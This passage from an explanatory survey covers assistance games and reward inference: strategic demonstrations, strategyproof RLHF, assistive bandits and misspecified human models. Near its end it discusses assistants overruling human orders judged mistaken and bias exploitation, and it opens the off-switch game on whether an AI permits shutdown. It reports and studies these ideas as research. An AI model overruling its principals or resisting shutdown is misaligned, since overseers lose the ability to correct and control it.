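Milli and Dragan tested both assistants on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or lost the person 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. This second group tended to visit more of the safe colours, and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

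As the theory predicts, the pragmatic assistant identified the reward function less accurately with people who weren't teaching than the literal assistant did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal assistant also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that not everyone in the teaching group taught as the model assumed. The pedagogic model fitted better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But the pragmatic assistant would still have been ahead at 90 per cent, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody identified.

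A more accurate model of human behaviour does not always help the assistant infer the reward function. Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic assistant a model that predicted people's moves much better, but its guesses about the reward function did not improve. They also prove that better prediction can lead to worse inference, using an example with two goals and nine observed actions. One model makes the nine actions four times as probable as the other model does, yet it gives the true goals a lower combined probability (0.125 instead of 0.148).

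The more accurate human model does worse in this example because the assistant's prior is wrong. One goal is twice as common as the other in the data, but the assistant considers them equally likely, and the less accurate model's error happens to compensate for this. With the correct prior, the more accurate model would do as well here as the less accurate one did. The problem remains in practice, since a designer rarely knows that both the prior and the human model are right.

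### Control for those who know how to use it

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic assistant responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is true in the Tetris game. With a prior of 0.25, a person with a literal assistant gets an L whatever they do, while a person with a pragmatic one can get either shape by choosing where to put one block. The literal assistant's average of 1.5 doesn't show that it fails everyone who wants the wide shape.

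But people benefit from this control only if they know how to use it. Someone who wants an L can get one from the pragmatic assistant by putting the block on top. If they don't know this, they will put it at the side half the time and get the wrong shape. The reply gives a good reason not to call the literal assistant safe, but it doesn't refute Milli and Dragan's ranking. Which assistant is better in practice depends on how many people teach and how quickly the others learn the convention from failures.

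The evidence suggests that only some people teach. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, told some players that their responses would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these players changed their behaviour to teach the AI to be fair, even when they could not benefit from it. They continued to behave this way in a later round that they knew would not train the AI, so a person who has stopped teaching may still not behave literally.

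*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) reports two later experiments in which people could choose whether to read how their data would train the AI. Most agreed to the training without reading the explanation, and they behaved much like people who had heard nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. An assistant that applied one model of human behavior to everybody would misread one of these groups, and a user's consent to training does not show which group they are in.

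### Why deceive an assistant that is on your side?

A human who shares a reward with the assistant has no reason to give it a false belief, as long as it interprets them correctly. Suppose the assistant would choose action a′ if it held a false belief, and a* if it knew the true θ. No action earns more reward than a* under the true θ, and the human receives the same reward as the assistant, so they can't do better with a′.

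In the office game, a human with θ at 0.49 makes one of each, which misleads an assistant that expects an expert. The false belief helps the human only because it leads the assistant to make 50 of each, as a fully informed assistant would, so this case isn't a real exception, though it may look like one. No available move conveys exactly 0.49, so the human chooses the closest useful message. In the optimal joint policy, the assistant interprets that message correctly and still makes 50 of each.

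People may have a reason to mislead an assistant that misinterprets them. Someone may enjoy a song but skip it because they expect a music service to flood them with similar ones. If the service had an accurate estimate of how much they liked the song and optimized only for their enjoyment, skipping it would gain them nothing. People may also have a reason to mislead an assistant that has other aims, such as keeping them listening for its owner's sake or satisfying several people at once.

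In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) looked for this behaviour with a music player they had built. They gave 750 people different descriptions of how the player learned their tastes, while controlling which songs it recommended. People who thought it learned mainly from likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who thought it learned mainly from listening time. Their behaviour also depended on whether they expected personal recommendations at the end, which suggests that they were trying to improve those recommendations.

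Nearly half of the participants said in a survey that they did similar things on real platforms. Some kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too much of them. Pressing "like" more often may be a form of teaching, but ignoring a favourite song misleads an assistant that takes behaviour literally. The experiment shows that people adapt to what they believe about an algorithm. It can't show how often this makes recommendations worse, because the participants' behaviour did not affect the songs they heard.

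### Two people and a thermostat

Suppose two people share an office. One wants it at 20 degrees and the other at 24. Each demonstrates a temperature, and an assistant sets the thermostat to the average. If both demonstrate the temperature they want, the result is 22. If each person's discomfort equals the square of the distance from their preferred temperature, each has a discomfort of 4, and the total of 8 is the lowest possible.

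The person who wants 24 can do better by demonstrating 28:

(20 + 28)/2 = 24

They now have no discomfort, but the other person's rises to 16. The assistant averaged correctly, but the total discomfort is twice the minimum possible.

The other person can respond by demonstrating 16, which brings the average back to 22. The first can then go to 32, and so on. One person wants the two demonstrations to add up to 40 and the other wants them to add up to 48, so they can't both be satisfied. They stop only when they reach the limits of the dial. If the dial runs from 10 to 30 degrees, they end up at opposite ends and the office is at 20. With different limits, the office could end up at another temperature.

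With more people, the assistant could use the median demonstration instead of the average. If a third person wants 22, the median is 22, and the person who wants 24 can't raise it by demonstrating 28 or even 40. Demonstrating a temperature below 22 could only make the office colder. Each of the three does best by demonstrating the temperature they actually want, whatever the others do.

### When demonstrations become votes

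Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested in 2016 that CIRL could be extended to groups of people with competing aims. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, made this extension. In their model, one assistant serves N people, each with a private reward function, and tries to maximize a measure of the group's welfare, such as the sum of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. In the version that they study most closely, people first demonstrate and the assistant then acts. A person's total is

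α × (reward from demonstrating) + (1 − α) × (reward from what the assistant does)

where α is the weight that the person gives to the demonstration itself. When α is small, a demonstration has almost no purpose except to influence the assistant. It is then much like a vote, and a famous result about voting applies. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that when a deterministic procedure gives every participant a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do, either one person decides alone or only two outcomes are possible.

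Voting for a less preferred option never helps when there are only two options, but it can when there are three. Suppose three people vote, with ties settled at random, and one of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for the second and third options, an honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth ⅓ on average, while a vote for the second option makes it win, which is worth 0.4. If the others vote for the first and second options, an honest vote is better because it makes the first option win, which is worth 0.5. The best vote therefore depends on how the others vote.

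An assistant could partly avoid this problem by picking one person at random and doing what that person demonstrated. Nobody would have a reason to lie, but the group could never get a compromise that isn't somebody's favourite. In 1978 Gibbard extended his theorem to procedures that use chance, and showed that few of them remove the reason to lie, other than lotteries of this kind and choices between two outcomes.

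The theorem doesn't apply to the middle-value thermostat because each person has one favourite temperature and likes other settings less the further they are from it. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), argues that preferences in real tasks often lack this structure, since a person may like two very different outcomes and dislike everything in between.

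One might still hope that working out a good lie is too difficult for people to bother. The follow-up shows that it is easy for a computer, at least against an assistant that pools everyone's demonstrations and applies a standard form of IRL. Such an assistant matches the average of the features in the demonstrations, such as how much time they spend on each kind of terrain. A person who wants to control the result should therefore aim for

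N × (features they want the assistant to produce) − (sum of the others' features)

In the thermostat case, this is 2 × 24 − 20 = 28. In a real grid, not every target is reachable, but a program can quickly find the closest feasible path. When Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues simulated two people, the best demonstration they found was honest when the two had similar tastes, but one person did better by misrepresenting their own tastes when the two differed greatly.

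### Raters with an agenda

The same difficulty arises when many people rate the outputs of a language model. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider raters who each want the finished model to suit their own tastes. They show that a single dishonest rater can almost completely ruin the result of one existing method. In their example, the rater pretends to have a strong preference about a feature that no rater cares about, which gives them a large influence over everything else.

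They then use Gibbard's theorem and a related result by Mark Satterthwaite to prove that, without further assumptions, any method that gives raters no reason to lie can do k times worse than the optimum, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, the group may get only a tenth of the reward it could have had. This can happen if the method always follows one rater and the other nine want the opposite, or if it always chooses between the same two outputs and both are nearly worthless to everyone.

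Their method works like the middle-value thermostat. It estimates a reward parameter for each rater, takes the median of each component across raters, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. This requires policies that can produce any combination of feature values within fixed limits, just as an office with a thermostat in every room can have any combination of temperatures. Under that condition and some others, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons would roughly halve it.

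### Making lies expensive

Raters lose nothing by clicking on an output they don't like, whereas a person who demonstrates a temperature has to experience it. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues think this difference explains part of what happened to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from tweets in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks in less than 24 hours. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such things has consequences.

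Let β now stand for how much a person cares about the demonstration compared with the assistant's later behaviour. (This is a different β from the one for reliability.) The person who wants 24 degrees then chooses a demonstration y that minimises

β(y − 24)² + ((20 + y)/2 − 24)²

if the other person demonstrates 20. The solution is to exaggerate by 4/(1 + 4β) degrees. When β is 0, this gives the original 4 degrees. When both parts matter equally, the person exaggerates by only 0.8 degrees and the office ends up at 22.4.

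The exaggeration shrinks as β grows but never quite disappears, because a tiny lie reduces the person's reward by almost nothing. If the dial moves only in whole degrees, however, the smallest lie is one degree. That lie loses the person β and reduces their later discomfort from 4 to 2.25, so honesty is better once β is above 1.75. The follow-up proves a general result of this kind for a finite set of options. If M is the largest possible reward and g is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one, every procedure makes honesty the best policy once β exceeds M/g. In a one-step choice, this is because a lie loses at least βg and gains at most M.

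Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues study such costs in a *bandit apprentice game*, named after the multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several levers. Each lever pays each person a fixed amount that only that person knows. The assistant sees which levers people pull, but not what they receive. After everyone has had T pulls, the assistant pulls one lever on behalf of the group.

Suppose the assistant treats each person's most common choice as their vote. To cast a false vote, a person has to pull the wrong lever in at least half of their T pulls. If their favourite is worth 0.5 and the next best is worth 0.4, they lose at least 0.1 × T/2 by doing this. The most they could gain from the assistant's single pull is 0.5, so lying can't benefit them when T is above 10. In general, T must exceed 2C/ε, where C is the most that any lever can be worth to a person and ε is the smallest gap between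 their favourite and the next best.

This gives a non-dictatorial way to choose among many outcomes while everyone is honest, which Gibbard's theorem rules out when votes don't themselves affect the voter's reward. But the assistant in this theorem acts only once. If it pulled the chosen lever a thousand times, a successful lie could be worth a thousand times as much, and the same argument would require over 10,000 pulls from each person. People usually want an assistant so that they can do less of the work themselves, and the less they do, the less their demonstrations matter for their own sake.

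Even a modest loss from giving a false demonstration can deter lying. In the vote with three people and three options, suppose each person's three values add up to 1. If a false demonstration loses the person nothing, one third of all possible sets of values give them a reason to lie in some situation. The follow-up shows that this falls to one ninth if demonstrating an option is worth as much as having the assistant choose it. The voter with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 then gets 0.5 + ⅓ ≈ 0.83 from an honest demonstration and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 from a false one, so they no longer lie. If their values were 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05, they would get 0.9 from lying and would still do it.

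Honest demonstrations may also leave out what the assistant most needs to know. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each honestly demonstrates their favourite, so the assistant never sees the middle option, although it is worth 0.8 to the pair and each favourite is worth only 0.6. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove that because of cases like this, an assistant that serves several honest people and learns only their favourites can lose a constant amount of reward in every round. It would lose nothing if it served one perfectly reliable person.

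To learn more than people's favourites, the assistant can carry out each option a person chooses only the first time they choose it. People who prefer earlier rewards will then choose options in order from favourite to least favourite, which reveals their full ranking. This procedure can still fall short of the best choice, because a ranking shows which options people prefer but not by how much. With M options, the best choice is worth at most about √(M log M) times what the procedure achieves, ignoring constants, or about 21 times for 100 options.

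## What if the human makes mistakes or is still learning?

The people who pulled the wrong lever in the bandit apprentice game did so to influence the assistant. People also choose badly because they slip, misjudge their chances or haven't yet found out what they like. The optimal joint policy gives an assistant little guidance about such people, because it prescribes behaviour they may not be capable of. The assistant's best response is still well defined, because it is a response to the human's policy, πᴴ, however many mistakes it contains.

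If the assistant's model of the human's policy πᴴ is wrong about the person's mistakes, they can end up worse off than with no help.

### Picking the wrong item

Suppose the expert in the office game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues slips with probability ε and makes two of the item they like less. The preferred item is worth ¾ on average and the other ¼, so the human's own two items are now worth 1.5 − ε. An assistant that trusts the human makes 90 of the same item, which is worth

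90 × [¾(1 − ε) + ¼ε] = 67.5 − 45ε

An assistant that ignores the human makes 50 of each item, which is worth 50, as before. A contrarian assistant makes 90 of whichever item the human did not make. The totals include the human's items.

| Assistant | Expected return | ε = 0 | ε = ½ | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trusts the human | 69 − 46ε | 69 | 46 | 23 |
| ignores the human | 51.5 − ε | 51.5 | 51 | 50.5 |
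| does the opposite | 24 + 44ε | 24 | 46 | 68 |

The assistant should trust the human's move only while the error rate ε is below 7/18, or about 39 per cent. Between 7/18 and 11/18 it should ignore the move, and above 11/18 it should do the opposite of what the move suggests. If the assistant knows that the human always errs, the total is 68, only 1 less than with a human who never errs, and that difference comes from the human's own two items. Mistakes do the most damage when they are about as common as correct choices, because the human's move then carries almost no information.

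An assistant that knows ε therefore never does worse than one that ignores the human, but an assistant that wrongly believes ε is zero can do much worse. The assistant's estimate doesn't have to be exact, though. If it assumes ε is 0.1 and the true value is 0.3, it loses nothing, because the same reply is best in both cases.

A fixed ε is also a harsh assumption, because a Boltzmann-rational human would make mistakes mostly when θ is close to ½, where they matter least.

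### Finding out by trying

In all of these games the human knows θ, even if they act on it imperfectly. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a human who has to discover their own preferences. There are several levers, each with its own distribution of rewards. In each round, the human asks for a lever, and the assistant pulls that lever or a different one. The human then sees which lever the assistant pulled and the resulting reward. The assistant sees the requests but never the rewards.

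The reward parameter θ now describes the payoff distributions, and the human's policy maps past pulls and payoffs to a request. The assistant's best response still solves a POMDP, but the hidden state includes what the human has learned so far as well as θ. Regret is the reward lost compared with always pulling the best lever.

An assistant can easily help someone who knows which lever is best but sometimes asks for the wrong one, by pulling whichever lever the person has requested most often. If there are two levers and the person asks for the better one 90 per cent of the time, Chan and colleagues' bound on the total expected regret is 2.5 times the difference between the levers' average payoffs. This bound holds however long the game lasts. If the person asks for the better lever only 60 per cent of the time, the bound is about 50 times the difference.

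No assistant can do this well for every learner. In some bandit problems, even a player who sees every payoff has regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, and the assistant has less information than that player.

The assistant can still succeed if the human asks for the lever with the best average so far more often than for any other, which is a fairly weak condition. The assistant keeps trying every lever, but less and less often, and in all other rounds it pulls the lever the human has requested most. The trials give the human accurate averages for every lever, including those they would never have tried, so the most common request eventually becomes the best lever. The average regret per round then shrinks to zero.

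### How copying locks in a mistake

Without the trial pulls, the assistant can make a temporary mistake permanent. Suppose a person's usual lunch is worth 0.5 every day, while a new dish is worth 1 on four days out of five and 0 on the fifth, for an average of 0.8. The person asks for the new dish once and gets it on a bad day. Its average so far is now 0, so a person who always chooses the option with the best average so far goes back to the usual lunch. An assistant that copies the most frequent request (and follows the latest one if there is a tie) serves the usual lunch from then on. Neither of them learns that the new dish is better, and the person loses an average of 0.3 a day.

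Chan and colleagues prove that when the human learns greedily, the human and the assistant can both settle on the familiar option. After that, nothing new happens that could change the human's mind.

Even without an assistant, a greedy learner could get stuck on the usual lunch. But a more curious person, who asks for something at random one day in ten, would eventually try the new dish again. The copying assistant treats these experiments as slips and serves the usual lunch anyway, so this person would be better off without it.

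### A poor learner who is easy to help

One simple strategy is to stay with a lever after a win and switch after a loss. Suppose one lever pays 1 with probability 0.8 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise they pay nothing. The player leaves the better lever after 20 per cent of pulls and the worse one after 60 per cent, so in the long run they pull the worse lever a quarter of the time. They never improve on this, and earn an average of 0.1 less per round than if they always pulled the better lever.

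An assistant that knows this habit can work out every payoff from the same player's requests. If the player asks again for the lever the assistant has just pulled, it paid 1, and if they ask for a different one, it paid 0. The assistant can then apply the best known strategy for an ordinary bandit, using the requests only as reports of the payoffs. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can reach the lowest regret possible for any player who sees the payoffs.

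So the person who plays best alone isn't necessarily the one who does best with help. What matters is how much their requests reveal. If there are N levers, each equally likely to be the best, and the assistant is to pull a wrong one with probability at most f, the requests must carry at least

(1 − f) log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which lever is best. With 16 levers and an error rate of 10 per cent, that is 2.6 bits.

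The result depends on the assistant being free to ignore the player's requests. When the rules let the player's own choices take effect, repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss became less attractive. A real person might also object to a machine that treats every request as feedback on the previous round.

### Help that ignores learning

Chan and colleagues then trained neural networks to assist several kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four levers. They also trained a network to assist someone who already knows the best lever but occasionally picks another by mistake, then tested it with the learners. The table shows the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

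| Simulated human | Assistant has the correct model | Assistant thinks the human knows the best lever | Assistant assumes a mostly greedy learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| mostly greedy learner | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

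The mostly greedy learner asks for the lever with the best record, except for one round in ten when it picks at random. Thompson sampling requests each lever as often as the evidence makes it likely to be the best. The upper credible limit rule favours levers that look promising or that the player has rarely tried. The Gittins index is the optimal strategy for a closely related problem, so it leaves almost nothing for an assistant to improve. (An assistant that simply carried out its requests would have scored zero, so the −0.71 reflects imperfect training.)

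An assistant that ignored the human's learning was worse than no assistant for four of the five learners. The loss was largest for the mostly greedy learner, probably because the assistant overruled its experiments, as in the lunch example. The exception was the learner that followed the upper credible limit rule, which researchers have used to model how people play such games. The simulations therefore show that ignoring learning can be a serious mistake, but not that it would usually hurt real people.

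An assistant that assumes the wrong kind of learning can also do harm. One trained for the upper credible limit rule lowered the mostly greedy learner's reward by 2.20. The safest choice in these tests was to assume a mostly greedy learner, since an assistant trained that way helped all four learners that had room to improve.

In another version, the assistant either pulled a lever itself or let the human pull one in each round. It learned to try all the levers first, so that the human could see the reward from each. It then watched the human choose, and finally pulled the lever that the human seemed to prefer. An assistant that assumed the human already knew the best lever skipped the initial trials.

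### Inferring the bias along with the reward

So far the designer has told the assistant what kind of mistakes to expect. In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022), the assistant infers this during the task by keeping a joint belief about θ and a bias parameter, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

One task is planning a day of sightseeing. Some of the simulated tourists have an anchoring bias, meaning they resist large changes to a plan. They won't consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

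Suppose the assistant suggests a museum two kilometres away and the tourist declines. An assistant that did not model anchoring would conclude that the tourist dislikes museums. Suppose instead that the assistant starts with even odds that the tourist likes museums and, independently, even odds that they are anchored. For simplicity, assume that tourists accept every museum that they like and are willing to consider. The refusal then rules out only the case where the tourist likes museums and is not anchored. The other three combinations are equally likely, so the probability that the tourist likes museums falls to ⅓, and the probability that they are anchored rises to ⅔. The assistant can then suggest a museum 200 metres from the route. If the tourist accepts, they like museums and must have declined the first one because of its distance.

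The planning algorithm accounts for this value of information. The assistant can't learn what kind of person it is helping from a suggestion that every kind would react to in the same way, so it has a reason to prefer suggestions that would draw different reactions.

De Peuter and Kaski ran 75 simulations of the sightseeing task, with 100 possible sights and an anchoring bias in about half of the tourists. After 11 interactions, assistants that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, produced significantly worse plans than the assistant that inferred the bias. Inferring bias had a similar benefit in a second task, where simulated managers stocking three products were too optimistic or too pessimistic about demand.

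### Why advise instead of act?

The assistant in these experiments mainly makes suggestions and leaves the decision to the human. In De Peuter and Kaski's model, the human first picks an action and then switches to the suggested one with probability

σ( β [Q(suggestion) − Q(own choice)] )

where Q is how good each action looks to the human, β is how reliably they choose, and σ converts the result into a probability. With β at 1, a suggestion that looks 3 points worse than the human's own choice has less than a 5 per cent chance of acceptance. If the assistant has misunderstood what the human wants, most of its bad ideas therefore have no effect. An assistant that acts directly has no such filter.

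In the stock-management task, the human earned 185.5 on average with an adviser and 123.7 alone. An assistant that watched the human for a while, inferred the reward and bias, and then took over earned at most 165.6. The advised human came close to the 187.6 earned by an automatic manager that knew the true reward function.

De Peuter and Kaski also tested an assistant that could either advise or act. It did better than the advice-only assistant in the sightseeing task but worse in stock management, where it earned 175.0. One likely reason is that a tourist can undo a change to the plan without penalty, while a manager can't undo a day's production. Acting directly also let this assistant bypass tourists whose bias made them refuse good suggestions, which raises the question of when an assistant should overrule someone.

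A drawback of advice is that the human has to stay involved. When the human could take only a few actions in the stock-management task, automating everything from the start without consulting them worked better.

The protection also works only for people who can recognize a bad suggestion. The students who accepted flawed changes to their research proposals were much less protected than these simulated humans. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases make people follow bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them. They also did not test what happens when the model of the human has the wrong form, because the simulated tourists and managers had exactly the kinds of bias that the assistant's model included.

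### What behaviour cannot reveal

An assistant that doesn't know what kinds of bias to look for faces a more basic problem. Suppose the office game is repeated with the same θ, and the human makes paperclips nine times out of ten. They might prefer paperclips and slip 10 per cent of the time, or prefer staples and slip 90 per cent of the time. Both explanations predict the same behaviour. If the assistant initially considers every value of ε from 0 to 1 equally likely, the two remain equally probable even after a million rounds, and it should go on making 50 of each. It can learn from the human only if it assumes that people are right more often than wrong.

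Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Their Theorem 1 states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward function is.

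Ordinary IRL is ambiguous too, since many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, but watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments largely resolves the ambiguity. More observation doesn't help here, because even an assistant that knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, still can't tell what they want. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

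Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. By this measure, some absurd explanations are among the simplest available:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
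- The person values each action they take for its own sake and is perfectly rational.
- The person hates each action they take and always chooses what they hate most.

Each of these explanations is barely longer than a description of the behaviour. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. One example is the human who prefers staples but slips 90 per cent of the time.

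The last step of the argument is that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments for this step and call it a conjecture. Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity could not distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image.

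They conclude that inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply them. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions. A designer could try to build these into the assistant. One difficulty is that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and the same person may describe their own values differently if the questions come in a different order.

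An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and calculate that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and conclude from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She calls in both cases, but her reasoning differs. Reading that reasoning would show which she wants only if the observer knew what each part of it meant, which is hard to work out when the reasoning takes place in a brain.

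For assistance games, the result means that the model of the human is part of the definition of help. Two assistants can observe the same person and make the same predictions but reach completely different conclusions about how to help, and nothing the person does will show which assistant is right.

### How accurate must the human model be?

Designers most often assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. No model of human behavior is exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small inaccuracy does.

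Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models tolerate when the assistant has unlimited data. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. An assistant using the Boltzmann model will still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies if, in every situation, people take the best actions more often than any others and take every action at least occasionally. This fits the office game, where many rounds would reveal the preferred item whenever ε is below ½, although a single choice is worth trusting only when ε is below 7/18. If the assistant also needs to rank all the other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong value of β but no other error.

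None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about how actions change the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the distance between two reward functions as 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. It proves that with any error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct result.

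Suppose, for example, that a reward function includes a bonus of 90 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 at the time of entry, so the two cancel out. People with and without this pair of rewards would then behave identically, so an assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't tell them apart. But if the correct factor is 0.95, a visit to the room has a net value of 90 − 95 = −5. With a bonus and penalty a thousand times larger, the net value would be −5,000, which could easily outweigh everything else the person cares about. A large enough bonus and penalty will have this effect however close the two discount factors are.

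Skalse and Abate also prove that, for the Boltzmann model and any other in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, an arbitrarily small error in predicted behaviour can lead to an almost completely wrong reward function. This result is less alarming for an assistance game, because their distance measure ignores how strong preferences are. Someone who barely prefers tea behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers coffee, yet their reward functions are opposites under this measure. Serving either of them the wrong drink would do very little harm in terms of J.

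### The case for optimism

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It first proves that in any problem with continuous actions, a human who differs only slightly from the assistant's model can lead the assistant to infer a badly wrong θ. But the proof relies on a contrived human, whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions the assistant happens to observe.

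Under a further condition, called strong log-concavity, they prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real human and the model

The divergence measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ, and c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to θ. If the divergence halves, so does the bound on the error. Roughly, the condition excludes people who turn away from an option as its reward rises and later come back to it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

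They also bound the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor, but the bound can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 80, even though a divergence of 1 is already large.

Their experiments provide better support. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them and used its play to infer where the pad was. As they moved the assistant's model of the player from near-perfect towards the imitation, the error in the inferred position fell steadily, and a slightly wrong model never produced a disastrous estimate.

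Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions with similar parameters can still lead to opposite behaviour.

The two sets of results are compatible because they cover different ranges of possible preferences. In Lunar Lander, only the position of the pad was unknown, so the assistant could not wrongly infer a hidden bonus for entering a room. Skalse and Abate consider every possible reward function in their results on the discount factor and the workings of the world, and they acknowledge that restricting the set might avoid the problem. In an assistance game, the designer imposes such a restriction by choosing Θ and the prior. A narrow choice makes the inference more stable but can exclude what the person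 wants.

Some errors in the human model are more dangerous than others. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers an assistant that is wrong about which options a person had. It gives the example of a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. An assistant that doesn't realize this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's true preferences would rank their choice last among the options the assistant thinks they had, so the assistant moves towards believing the opposite of the truth.

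### When irrationality helps

A person with a known bias can be easier to understand than a perfectly rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates a driver who has to merge into traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two other cars, however much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed starts to overtake by going off the road. The short-sighted driver's behaviour therefore reveals something about how much they care about speed, which the rational driver's does not.

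Identifying which of the four possible reward functions was correct with complete certainty would have required 1.39 units of information. Watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead provided 0.004 units, while watching the one who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70.

Random mistakes can be informative too. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two options, whether it is slightly or much better. A Boltzmann-rational person sometimes takes the worse one, and does so more often when the two are close in value. Over many choices, the frequency of these mistakes shows how strong the preference is.

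Chan, Critch and Dragan tested eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, in 20 small random environments. For seven of them, at least one degree of the bias made the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did, as long as the assistant correctly modeled the bias. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

When the assistant instead assumed that biased humans were merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess before watching them. But knowing the type of bias was often enough, even without knowing its strength. An assistant that expected one form of short-sightedness also did better than one that expected only noise when the human had a different form. This is encouraging because designers may learn from psychology that people are short-sighted without being able to measure how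 short-sighted a particular user is.

The experiments used simulated people so that the assistant's conclusions could be checked against the true reward function. Inferring a real person's reward function from behaviour, or asking them about it, would have required deciding in advance which biases affected the answer.

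## Does helping someone mean doing what they say?

An assistant that allows for people's mistakes will sometimes conclude that an order is a mistake. In the office game, an assistant that knew people usually picked the wrong item did best by making the other one, so it was helpful without being obedient. An assistance game rewards the assistant for raising J, and following orders does this only when they are at least as good as what the assistant would have chosen.

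### The off-switch game

People want a machine to obey the order to stop more than any other. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this order in a game where the assistant and the human each make one decision. The assistant is considering an action worth U to the human, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

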